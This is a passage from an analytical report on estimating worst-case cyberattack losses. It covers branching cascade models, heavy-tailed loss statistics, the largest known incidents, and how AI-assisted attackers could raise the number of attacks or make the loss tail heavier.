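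The bankruptcy study guards against the same mistake. It estimates the branching ratio, n, with a method by Hardiman and Bouchaud that measures how much the number of events varies between long periods. If events are independent, the variance of that number equals its average, and contagion multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − n)². A variance four times the average would therefore imply a ratio of 0.5. But recessions also make bankruptcies vary, so the study first adjusts for swings that the economic cycle may have caused. Cyberattacks have no equally well-measured cycle to adjust for.

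Even the 0.36 figure is the number of list entries that each entry appears to trigger, not R as defined here, and it is unclear whether it overstates or understates follow-on breaches. In that fit, the boost from each attack lasts about 13 hours on average, while the delays in the traced chains ran from hours to more than two months. A follow-on breach in the third month would therefore count as background. If a gang hit several companies in one day, its attacks would seem to trigger one another even if it took nothing from one company to use against the next. Hackmageddon also records some whole campaigns as a single entry. Of its 30 entries for attacks on Log4j, a widely used piece of software with a serious flaw, 14 name the target only as multiple organisations.

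*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a review of insurers' methods, describes a more basic limitation of Hawkes models. They work from the top down, leaving out how an infection passes from one victim to another, and there is little data to calibrate them. They can help an insurer predict how many claims will arrive in a bad month, but are much less useful for predicting what would happen if thieves became faster, because they don't represent a thief using a credential.

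### What the simple model leaves out

The branching model ignores the difference between suppliers and ordinary victims. Epidemiologists represent such differences with a dispersion parameter, k. The smaller k is, the more the spread depends on a few cases. *Downgrading disease transmission risk estimates using terminal importations* includes k in its chain-size formula, which also works for breaches.

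With R at 0.9 and an illustrative k of 0.1, about 79% of seeds lead to no further victims, compared with 41% when all victims are alike. The average cascade still has ten victims, so the cascades that do spread are much larger, and the standard deviation of cascade size rises from 30 to 95. With R at 1.2 and the same k, about 97% of cascades die out. Years of small cascades would therefore be weak evidence that a large one won't happen, because the rare cascade that keeps growing probably starts at, or soon reaches, a victim with unusually wide access.

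The race formula also assumes that thieves have unlimited labour, so each credential gets used at the same rate however many others are waiting. Suppose a gang can act on only ten openings a day, where an opening is a usable route into another victim, and owners close each one after five days on average. With ten openings waiting, each waits about a day to be used, and if m is 1.2, R is exactly 1. With a hundred waiting, the average wait is ten days and R falls to 0.4. The cascade stops accelerating because the gang can add no more than ten victims a day, however much it has stolen. Ten times as much labour, whether from recruits or AI agents, would raise the number of waiting openings at which R equals 1 from ten to a hundred.

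A gang can also sell access it has no time to use. According to SpyCloud, access brokers charge around $700 for an ordinary account at a company and around $1,300 for an administrator's. These prices suggest that there is no large surplus of ready-to-use access, since sellers offered the old LinkedIn logins at tens of thousands per dollar. Labour may be scarce mainly at an earlier stage, when someone has to turn stolen files into working access.

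Finally, cascades can run out of targets, as worms do in the logistic model. If an attack works on only a limited group of organisations, R falls in proportion to the share still untouched. Starting from an R of 1.2, the cascade stops accelerating after it has hit a sixth of the group. Existing breaches still lead to others, and if the cascade becomes large, it ends after hitting about 31%. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) applies a model of this kind to the ransomware group LockBit, treating each target as susceptible, infected or recovered (SIR). The paper uses this approach rather than a Hawkes process because it follows one particular contagion over a limited time.

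The ceiling is less firm for stolen credentials than for a worm with one exploit, because staff create new accounts and keys every day and a victim that has recovered from one theft can suffer another. Some victims may also not know they are infected. *Bending the Curve* (2026), which treats ransomware as an epidemic, suggests adding a separate state for intruders who have established themselves in a network but not yet acted. Unused stolen access would fit that state too. A cascade may therefore seem to have run out of targets while attackers still hold access they have not used, which a count of known victims would miss.

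## How can past incidents be used to estimate the worst case?

The branching model counts victims rather than money, and it needs a value of R that nobody has measured well. Another way to estimate the worst case is to collect the losses from past incidents, work out how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and extend that pattern beyond the largest loss so far. Seismologists do this for earthquakes. It is harder for cyberattacks because the record covers less than thirty years and a few events dominate it.

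### Heavy tails

Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 incidents since 1998 that each affected many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The five largest make up about two-thirds of the $356 billion total. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events cause a large share of all losses.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, also called a power law:

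P(loss > x) = (u/x)^α

Here u is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the chance of a loss falls as the loss grows. Extreme losses are more common when α is smaller. Losses ten times as large are 20 times as rare if α is 1.3, ten times as rare if α is 1, and only five times as rare if α is 0.7.

If the exponent α is 1 or less, losses have no finite average. If losses are sorted into bands of $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and so on, each band has losses ten times as large as the band below but 10^α times fewer of them, so its total is 10^(1 − α) times as large. When α is 1.3, each band adds about half as much as the one below, so the sum is finite, as the average cascade is when R is 0.5. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and when α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below, so in both cases the sum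 grows without limit.

Any actual list of losses still has an average. But if α is 1 or less, that average tends to keep rising as the list gets longer, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs most of the earlier losses combined.

### Ten events a year

The table uses an illustrative figure of ten events a year that each cost more than $100 million. It shows how often a loss above $10 billion would then occur, and the average total loss per year if no single loss could exceed a certain cap. The rates for losses above $10 billion ignore the cap, which would lower them a little.

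| Tail exponent | Events above $10 billion per year | Average wait | Yearly total, cap of $100 billion | Yearly total, cap of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.025 | 40 years | $3.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 years | $6.9 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | $16 billion | $35 billion |

The rate of very large losses differs by a factor of 16 between the top and bottom rows, but ten years of observation would do little to tell the rows apart. The chance of seeing no such loss in that time is 78% if the exponent is 1.3, 37% if it is 1.0 and 2% if it is 0.7. The chance of seeing exactly one is 19%, 37% and 7%, respectively. A decade with none would be strong evidence against 0.7 but would only weakly favor 1.3 over 1.0, and a decade with exactly one would not rule out any of the three.

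The smaller events carry information too. The standard estimate uses every loss above the threshold:

α ≈ n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

Here n is the number of events, and the standard error of the estimate is about α/√n. A hundred events would be enough to estimate an exponent of 1.0 to within about 0.2 either way, which would separate the three rows. But that would take ten years of records with a cost estimate for every event above $100 million, and no such list exists. With 24 events, as on Johansmeyer's list, the margin is about 0.4, which is wide enough to include all three rows.

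### Thresholds and caps

Losses rarely follow a Pareto law over their whole range, so analysts usually fit only the largest ones. They choose a threshold u and fit the amounts by which losses exceed it to the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is a loss above the threshold, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto with an exponent of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the probability of large losses falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u − β/ξ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme events, shows that this formula approximates the tail of almost any common distribution if the threshold is high enough. A high threshold leaves few events to fit, though, and a low one lets ordinary losses distort the result.

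A cap makes the average finite for any exponent. In the table, raising the cap from $100 billion to $1 trillion adds about 7% to the yearly total when the exponent is 1.3 and more than doubles it when the exponent is 0.7. When the tail is very heavy, an analyst therefore needs to know the cap as well as the exponent, but past events provide little evidence about a cap that none of them has reached.

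Cascades also have a soft cap. In the simple branching model with R just below 1, the number of victims follows a Pareto law with an exponent of 0.5 up to the cap, and larger cascades quickly become rarer beyond it. The cap is about 190 victims when R is 0.9 and about 20,000 when R is 0.99, so a small error in R can change it by a factor of about 100.

### Studies of stolen records

Most early studies measured breaches by the number of personal records stolen, since companies disclose that number more often than costs. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents, mainly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 records followed a Pareto law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was about the same before and after July 2006, when the number of breaches stopped rising, and across businesses,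 universities, government bodies and medical institutions.

With an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of breaches. If breaches arrive at a steady rate, doubling the time span multiplies the total by about 2.6. Data security can therefore seem to be getting worse only because the count covers a longer period.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each from 2007 to April 2015. Breaches of that size were fewer than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for over 99% of the stolen records. They occurred at a steady rate of about 76 a year but grew larger, as the tail exponent of their size distribution fell from 0.57 to 0.37. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the sizes and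 estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half in five years.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated that maximum from the 50 largest breaches and warned that it might not hold, because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users. It probably didn't hold. According to the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), the 100 largest incidents of the previous five years exposed 10 billion records. That is an average of 100 million each, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 200 or 300 million. Wheatley and colleagues' highest forecast for 2015 to 2019 comes to about 3.7 billion records. The two studies may count records differently, but a gap that large suggests the fitted cap was the largest breach so far plus a margin.

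In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) studied 2,253 breaches made public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015. They found no upward trend in the size or number of breaches, even among those of 500,000 records or more. They also showed that a heavy tail can easily produce alarming headlines. One industry report implied that the number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year, but a jump that large appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons in simulations with no trend.

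### Pareto or lognormal?

Edwards and colleagues tried more than 20 distributions and found that the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fit best. They say the tail of their lognormal can't be told apart from the power law Maillart and Sornette found.

A lognormal looks like a Pareto law whose exponent slowly rises with breach size. With the values that Edwards and colleagues published for malicious breaches, the exponent is 0.43 at 50,000 records, 0.85 at 10 million and 1.05 at 100 million. Either curve fits over the range that contains most of the data, but they differ for the largest breaches, where there are only a handful of examples and where a worst-case estimate has to be made.

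The choice of model matters even for breaches that aren't especially rare. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 53.6% chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records in the year from September 2015, or about 0.8 such breaches a year. Wheatley and colleagues' figures imply about five. They counted roughly 50 US breaches a year above 50,000 records and gave each a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million, though the 10% comes from worldwide data.

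Breaches in the months before the forecast support the higher figure. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records, the dating site Ashley Madison 37 million, the US government's personnel office 21.5 million and the insurer Premera 11 million. At a rate of 0.8 such breaches a year, the chance of four or more in one year is under 1%. This is not decisive, because it is easy to pick out a bad year in hindsight, but Edwards and colleagues also acknowledge that their lognormal distribution deviates from the data at the largest sizes. The Pareto law was probably the better guide to the biggest breaches of that period, and a cautious estimate of the worst case should use it.

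Later work has also challenged the finding of no trend. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, used three large databases and found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. They corrected for reporting delay, which makes counts for the latest years too low because some incidents haven't come to light yet.

### From records to money

The number of records stolen is a poor guide to what a breach costs. Edwards and colleagues compared two cost formulas. The first assumes a flat $201 per record. In the second, fitted by the analyst Jay Jacobs, the cost grows roughly as the number of records to the power 0.76. For a breach of 100 million records, the first gives $20 billion and the second gives $2.5 billion. The researchers' forecast for three years of US breaches therefore ranged from under $4 billion to $179 billion.

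The formula used to convert records into money also changes the tail exponent. A flat price per record leaves the exponent the same, but the other formula turns an exponent of 0.7 for records into 0.92 for money, because a breach ten times as large costs only about six times as much. Two studies could therefore find the same exponent for records and still report different exponents for money.

Some of the costliest incidents involve no stolen records, as when malware wipes computers or stops a factory, so counting records misses their cost. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) instead uses cost data from a database of operational losses, meaning losses from failures of people, systems and procedures. It builds on *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015), which extracted 994 cyber losses from such a database. The 2019 paper uses a threshold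 to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks", so an insurer can price routine losses from plentiful data and treat the extremes separately.

### The largest known losses

Johansmeyer's list is the most complete set of large monetary losses. He gathered 93 published loss estimates for the 24 incidents and picked one for each, using his own judgement where the estimates conflicted. He left out attacks aimed at a single victim, so the table below adds three of those.

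The first is the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their economic damage, put the cost at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. The factories stopped production for about five weeks, at a modelled cost to the company of £108 million a week. This comes to £540 million, less than a third of the total. Most of the rest came from the slow restart and from losses at suppliers and dealers. More than 5,000 organisations lost money, but the estimate covers only their UK operations.

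The other two are thefts of cryptocurrency. On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, probably after compromising a software engineer's laptop (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit thieves first broke into a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied the exchange's wallet software, and used that access to tamper with the page where Bybit's staff approved transfers.

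| Incident | Loss in 2025 dollars | Range of estimates, in original dollars | Was it a cascade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, email worm, 2003 | $73 billion | $30–37 billion | Loosely |
| MyDoom, email worm, 2004 | $73 billion | $4–38.5 billion | Loosely |
| Klez, email worm, 2001 | $40 billion | $9–20 billion | Loosely |
| ILOVEYOU, email worm, 2000 | $32 billion | $8–15 billion | Loosely |
| Yaha, Swen, Mimail, Storm Worm and Conficker, 2003–2008 | $16–22 billion each | Mostly one estimate each | Unclear |
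| NotPetya, 2017 | $13 billion | $3–57 billion | Yes |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion (2026 dollars) | One estimate | No known link to an earlier victim |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $5.2 billion | $4 billion | No, it spread through a software flaw |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | $2.1–2.8 billion | No, suppliers lost orders but nobody broke into them |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1–5.4 billion | No, shared failure |
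| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | One estimate | No, customers lost a service |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | One estimate | Yes, through its wallet supplier |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion | $1–16 billion | No, parallel exploitation |

The email worms are loosely cascades because they collected addresses from each infected computer and mailed themselves to those addresses, so an infection at one company supplied the means of reaching the next, though an email address is not much of a secret. NotPetya and the Bybit theft are the only clear cascades in the table, and the Bybit theft had only two known victims. The list's latest incident is from 2024, so it leaves out the theft of Drift's tokens, Shai-Hulud and TeamPCP. Any estimate of a large cascade's cost based on these figures relies on one large modern example and a group of old ones that only partly fit the definition.

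The old figures are also the weakest. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, Johansmeyer chose estimates from mi2g, a security firm that published no method and that critics accused of spreading fear. He oddly counts this criticism as a sign of the firm's credibility. A second group of estimates for Klez is about half as large as mi2g's.

The entries don't all measure the same kind of loss either. In the Jaguar Land Rover attack, the economy lost the cars that the company couldn't build, while in the Binance theft, money moved from the company to the thieves. Condon (2026) reports in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* that Binance could cover 90% of the missing assets from its reserves in the same currencies and promised to repay customers in full. The figure for Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, is an April 2024 forecast of what the attack would cost its parent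 company that year.

### One list, three exponents

The formula for α, applied to Johansmeyer's list, gives very different values depending on the starting year. The last column shows how often a loss above $100 billion would occur, given each value of α and the number of incidents per year in the same period.

| Incidents counted | Number | Tail exponent | Standard error | One loss above $100 billion every |
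|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2025 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 13 years |
| 2005–2025 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 56 years |
| 2013–2025 | 7 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 280 years |

The first row depends on the doubtful mi2g figures, and the last uses seven incidents, so its exponent could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 1.8. Johansmeyer would favour the later period because he thinks the internet has become harder to damage as it has matured. He points out that 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004 and that no incident since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. The decline of worms that scan for one fixed flaw supports his view. But the losses would show the same pattern if one firm had exaggerated them in the early 2000s and nobody had done so afterwards.

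### Counting victims instead

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of extreme losses, makes up for the shortage of large losses by including small ones. It used a language model to read descriptions of insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group claims that came from the same event. A hand check of 600 claims found four mislabelled. The grouping produced more than 150 events with at least two victims, linked to over 5,000 claims.

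One study measured each event by the number of insured organisations that claimed for it, adjusted for the number of claims in that year. Claim payments don't show the full cost, because an insurer pays nothing below the deductible or above the policy's limit. The number of victims was a fair substitute for cost, since the four events in the study period that had cost about $1 billion or more (MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike and CDK Global, a supplier of software to car dealers) were all among the ten largest by number of victims.

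The tail exponent was 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues report the exponent as 1.74 because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is always larger by one. Even 150 events were not enough to distinguish a Pareto law from a lognormal or from a Pareto law with a cap.

Henderson and colleagues then extended the pattern to estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would occur every 206 years on average. Valuing MOVEit at $2 billion, they put the loss from such an event at $200 billion. They find this reassuring because natural disasters have caused losses that large twice in the past 20 years.

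The 206-year estimate is uncertain. It is the average over 10,000 refits of the data, which have a standard deviation of 621 years, so a minority of refits with very long waits pulled it up. The best single exponent gives about 127 years. An insurer would do better to average the yearly probabilities than the waiting times, because this gives more weight to refits in which a disaster is likely and shortens the expected wait. The conversion to dollars also assumes that 100 times as many victims means 100 times the loss, although the CDK Global incident cost about as much as the MOVEit one with far fewer claims.

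### What the records leave out

Many breaches never reach a database. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys of security staff that put unreported incidents at 60% to 89%. If those figures are right and large and small breaches are equally likely to go unreported, the exponent is unaffected, but the true number of events is 2.5 to 9 times the recorded number. Small breaches probably go unreported more often, though. Maillart and Sornette argued that thefts from home computers alone should have filled their database with tiny incidents, but it had almost none. Fitting only the losses above a threshold mostly solves this problem, but it doesn't help with incidents of unknown size, which made up almost 40% of those Wheatley and colleagues had. They left these out, so if many were large, the risk is higher than they calculated.

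Databases can also split one cascade into several events. Cybersecurity Dive names five companies that each lost more than $1 billion in a cyber incident, and two of them, Merck and FedEx, were victims of NotPetya. A list organised by company would show two losses of about $1 billion instead of one of more than $10 billion. Splitting cascades this way removes the largest events and adds medium ones, so the tail looks thinner than it is. The grouping by Henderson and colleagues corrects for this where the claims mention a common cause. But a company whose data was stolen with an old password often can't identify a common cause, so its claim will look like an isolated incident.

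Fitting a tail to past events also assumes that the process behind them stays the same. Email worms caused most of the largest losses on Johansmeyer's list, but those worms and the networks they ran on don't resemble the package worms and cloud tokens of 2026. Including the early years adds data from outdated conditions, while dropping them leaves hardly any data. The shortage is extreme for worms that spread without human help, of which only WannaCry and NotPetya have caused losses in the billions since 2008.

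No incident on the list since 1998 has cost $100 billion, but on that evidence alone, it is hard to rule out a yearly chance of one that large somewhat below 10%. Even if the yearly chance were 10%, a run of 28 years without one would still happen about 5% of the time.

### Scenarios

Some analysts describe a specific disaster instead of extrapolating from past incidents. Johansmeyer discusses two scenarios commissioned by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. A 2015 study estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and a 2023 study estimated that a major attack on the financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Henderson and colleagues cite a study of six other extreme scenarios, with losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion. The highest of these estimates is 5,000 times the lowest because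 the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

Scenarios also lack probabilities. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), which models an outage at a cloud provider that hits nearly all of an insurer's customers at once, says that nobody has quantified in advance how likely its scenarios are. It assumes that each customer's loss is moderate and that the insurer is in danger because so many customers claim together. A cascade through a popular supplier could endanger an insurer in the same way, even if no victim's loss were unusually large.

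Contagion models are a compromise because they derive the size of the loss from how the attack spreads. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* simulates an outbreak in which an insurer's chance of losing more than €1 million in a day is negligible at the start, reaches 60% on day 24 and becomes negligible again at the end. The heavy tail appears only near the outbreak's peak, so an insurer that estimated its daily losses from ordinary months would miss it.

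## How should those estimates change for attackers who use AI?

The loss records mostly end in 2024, before attackers had AI agents, so an estimate for attackers who use AI has to start from those records and adjust for AI's effects. AI could increase the number of attacks, make the tail of the loss distribution heavier (a smaller tail exponent), or raise the maximum loss from a single event.

### Three ways to move the tail

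The first row of the table repeats the earlier illustrative case of ten events a year above $100 million, a tail exponent of 1.3 and no loss above $100 billion. Each row below it changes one thing.

| Change | Losses above $10 billion | Average total loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 40 years | $3.8 billion |
| Twice as many events | One in 20 years | $7.6 billion |
| Exponent of 1.0 instead of 1.3 | One in 10 years | $6.9 billion |
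| Ceiling of $1 trillion | One in 40 years | $4.1 billion |

Doubling the number of events doubles the rate of losses above $10 billion, while lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 1.0 quadruples it (100^0.3). The effect of the lower exponent grows with the size of the loss, so losses above $100 billion become eight times as common (1,000^0.3), if the ceiling allows them. Doubling the events adds more to the average yearly loss, however, so an analyst who looked only at averages would focus on the change that does less to increase the risk of extreme losses.

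Doubling the loss from every attack would not make the tail heavier. With an exponent of 1.3, it would make losses above any given size about 2.5 times as common (2^1.3), the same effect as having 2.5 times as many events.

AI agents that run familiar attacks on more targets increase the number of events. The tail gets heavier if agents shift attacks towards suppliers or strike many users of one product at once. If AI pushes the reproduction number closer to 1, the ceiling on the size of a cascade rises steeply.

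AI companies' danger thresholds mostly concern the number of attacks and the skill they require. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and Meta's refers to flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. Neither threshold measures how large the worst attack might be. xAI's threshold does cover size and is set at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

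### Nine models of AI-assisted crime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to quantify AI's effect. It presents nine models, each for one kind of attacker and target. To estimate the expected yearly loss, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

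| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Rises most |
| Small group | Buying stolen credentials, then extortion over stolen data | Rises |
| Small group | Spreading infostealers and selling the access | Rises |
| Crime syndicate | Flooding a service with traffic to shut it down | Rises |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against small firms | Rises |
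| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against large firms | Falls |
| State hackers | Sabotage of a small power company | Rises |
| State hackers | Sabotage of a large power company | Rises |
| Leading state hackers | Espionage against a weapons maker | Falls |

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through every necessary stage, so the model multiplies the chances of success at each stage. Small improvements across the stages therefore compound. With five stages and a 70% chance at each, 17% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 80%, 33% do.

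The team first estimated each number in the model for a world without useful AI, using police, company and press reports. To link AI's abilities to crime, they then used two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team asked the experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task.

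The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine answered this question for ransomware attacks on small firms. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They then discussed their differences and revised their answers. This risk model alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight risk models, the team used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as five different specialists. One human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to produce a distribution of expected loss for each risk model.

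Expected losses rose in seven of the nine models when attackers used the AI of late 2025, and rose further with an AI that could solve every task. No single factor explained the increase across all the models, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Part of the second scenario has since happened, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all of Cybench in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026).

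The simulated experts are the weakest part of the study, especially for worst cases. On the one model that both groups judged, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The humans' distributions also developed heavier tails as the AI improved, while the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern.

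The same weakness helps explain why AI appeared to reduce losses in two models. The simulated experts argued, plausibly, that current tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. But they also replaced lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which leave out the rare huge losses that pull an average up. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They acknowledge that their distributions show how uncertain the experts were about the average yearly loss, not how bad a bad year could be. They also write that "rare but catastrophic outcomes contribute substantially to expected harm" and that modelling those outcomes separately would probably improve the estimates.

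The second gap is the later use of stolen credentials. The model of access sellers ends when the credentials go on sale. It includes a rough figure for later ransomware attacks but leaves out every other use. Another of the nine models begins with criminals buying credentials, but the two aren't connected, so more stolen logins in the first don't lead to more attacks in the second. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) don't claim to cover diffuse risks that work through cascading effects over time. Their example is disruption of the job market, but a stolen password that a thief uses three years later poses a similar problem.

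### What adding cascades would take

Murray and colleagues suggest chaining the models together. Each model would then also have to output how many breaches of every other type one breach makes possible. Together, these numbers would form a table like the one epidemiologists use for diseases that spread between different groups of people.

Suppose there are only two types of victim, ordinary companies and suppliers. A breach at an ordinary company leads on average to 0.2 breaches at other ordinary companies and 0.02 at suppliers. A breach at a supplier leads to 5 at ordinary companies and 0.1 at other suppliers. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose also that AI lets thieves use twice as much of what they steal, which doubles all four averages.

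| Where the cascade starts | Average victims before | Average victims after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Supplier | 9.4 | 132.5 |

The overall reproduction number rises from 0.47 to 0.94, and cascades become 7 to 14 times as large. A model that handled each type of attack separately would miss this growth, because it comes from breaches at companies leading to breaches at suppliers, which lead to more breaches at companies.

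The historical figures already include attacks that began with stolen credentials, so multiplying them by the full size of a cascade would count those attacks twice. The right multiplier is the ratio of the new average cascade size to the old one. In the simplest model, a rise in R from 0.3 to 0.45 increases the average cascade from 1.43 victims to 1.82, so losses should rise by 27% if every victim loses about the same.

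### Other estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Murray and colleagues to a more capable AI. It started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion that includes spending on defence. For comparison, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The paper calculated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, or about 14%.

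Most of the inputs, apart from the starting figure, are the team's own assumptions. The calculation lets AI increase the number of attacks and their chance of success but holds the damage from each success fixed, so it covers only the first of the three changes, more attacks. A 14% rise in events would turn one $10 billion loss every 40 years into one every 35 years. The team names credential theft that feeds ransomware as a link the calculation leaves out.

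*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure from a survey of 272 AI specialists. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's answers between rounds. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons & cyberattacks" by 2030 was 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

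The panel's 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year if spread evenly. For a single $100 billion cyber loss, Johansmeyer's list implies a five-year chance of 32%, 9% or 2%, depending on the starting year. The panel's figure falls inside that range, but it covers a broader category that includes biological and autonomous weapons, and the $100 billion need not come from a single event. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year, which suggests the threshold applies to yearly totals. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, the extra cost of cybercrime would pass $100 billion within 18 months without any large incident. The panel members were also AI risk specialists, and Saeri and colleagues cite research that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

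Insurers mostly work with scenarios, which are more useful for setting a ceiling. Lloyd's (2023) describes a $3.5 trillion scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the United States $1.1 trillion over five years, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The scenario predates AI agents. It also counts lost business across the world economy, so the $3.5 trillion is not directly comparable with insured losses.

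A heavier tail would also undermine insurance, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains for policies that cover mistakes by AI agents. Insurers normally become safer by selling more policies, since losses average out. But when losses are independent and heavy-tailed, the total loss that an insurer has a given small chance of exceeding grows roughly as the number of policies to the power 1/α, where α is the tail exponent. Selling ten times as many policies brings in ten times the premiums. If α is 1.3, that total grows only about sixfold, so pooling helps, but if α is 0.7, it grows about 27-fold, so pooling makes the insurer less safe.

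In 2026, central banks and the IMF worried most about many firms being hit at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues argue that AI endangers finance mainly by increasing the scale of attacks rather than by creating new kinds. Banks share cloud services, software and suppliers, so an attacker who finds flaws faster can hit many banks in the same few days. In this report's terms, this is mostly parallel exploitation or shared failure, and it would make the tail heavier even if R stayed the same. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) adds that the risk doesn't depend on any one model, because several advanced tools will probably appear and spread.

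The IMF note gives no probability or cost for such an event. Its chart of shrinking times to exploit uses data from Zero Day Clock, which has the dating problems described earlier. Its better evidence is that ordinary failures have already spread. For example, outages of the euro area's payment system in 2025 and the Bank of England's in 2023 affected core markets.

### The sceptics' case

Murray and colleagues largely accept the objection that test scores predict real crime poorly. Neither of their benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase they found was in phishing. A test also stops being informative once a model solves all of it, as Mythos Preview did with Cybench. Anterola and colleagues preferred a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten tries. No model released before 2026 had completed it. But nobody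 defended the simulated network as a real security team would.

A test run on a small computing budget also understates what a well-funded attacker could do. In the 32-step test, models did up to 59% better with ten times the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. Google and Microsoft have since described real intrusions by agents, so the evidence that AI-assisted crime happens no longer depends on benchmarks. Their reports don't yet show how much total losses have risen.

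Sceptics also point out that criminals are limited by how fast they can turn access into money. The simulated experts similarly cited police attention and a lack of infrastructure as reasons why each attacker would not make many more attempts. These limits are a good reason to doubt that losses from ordinary ransomware will rise in step with the number of break-ins, but a weaker reason to doubt the worst case. The Binance thieves took money directly. NotPetya destroyed data, and Jaguar Land Rover's losses came largely from stopped production, so neither depended on the attacker collecting anything.

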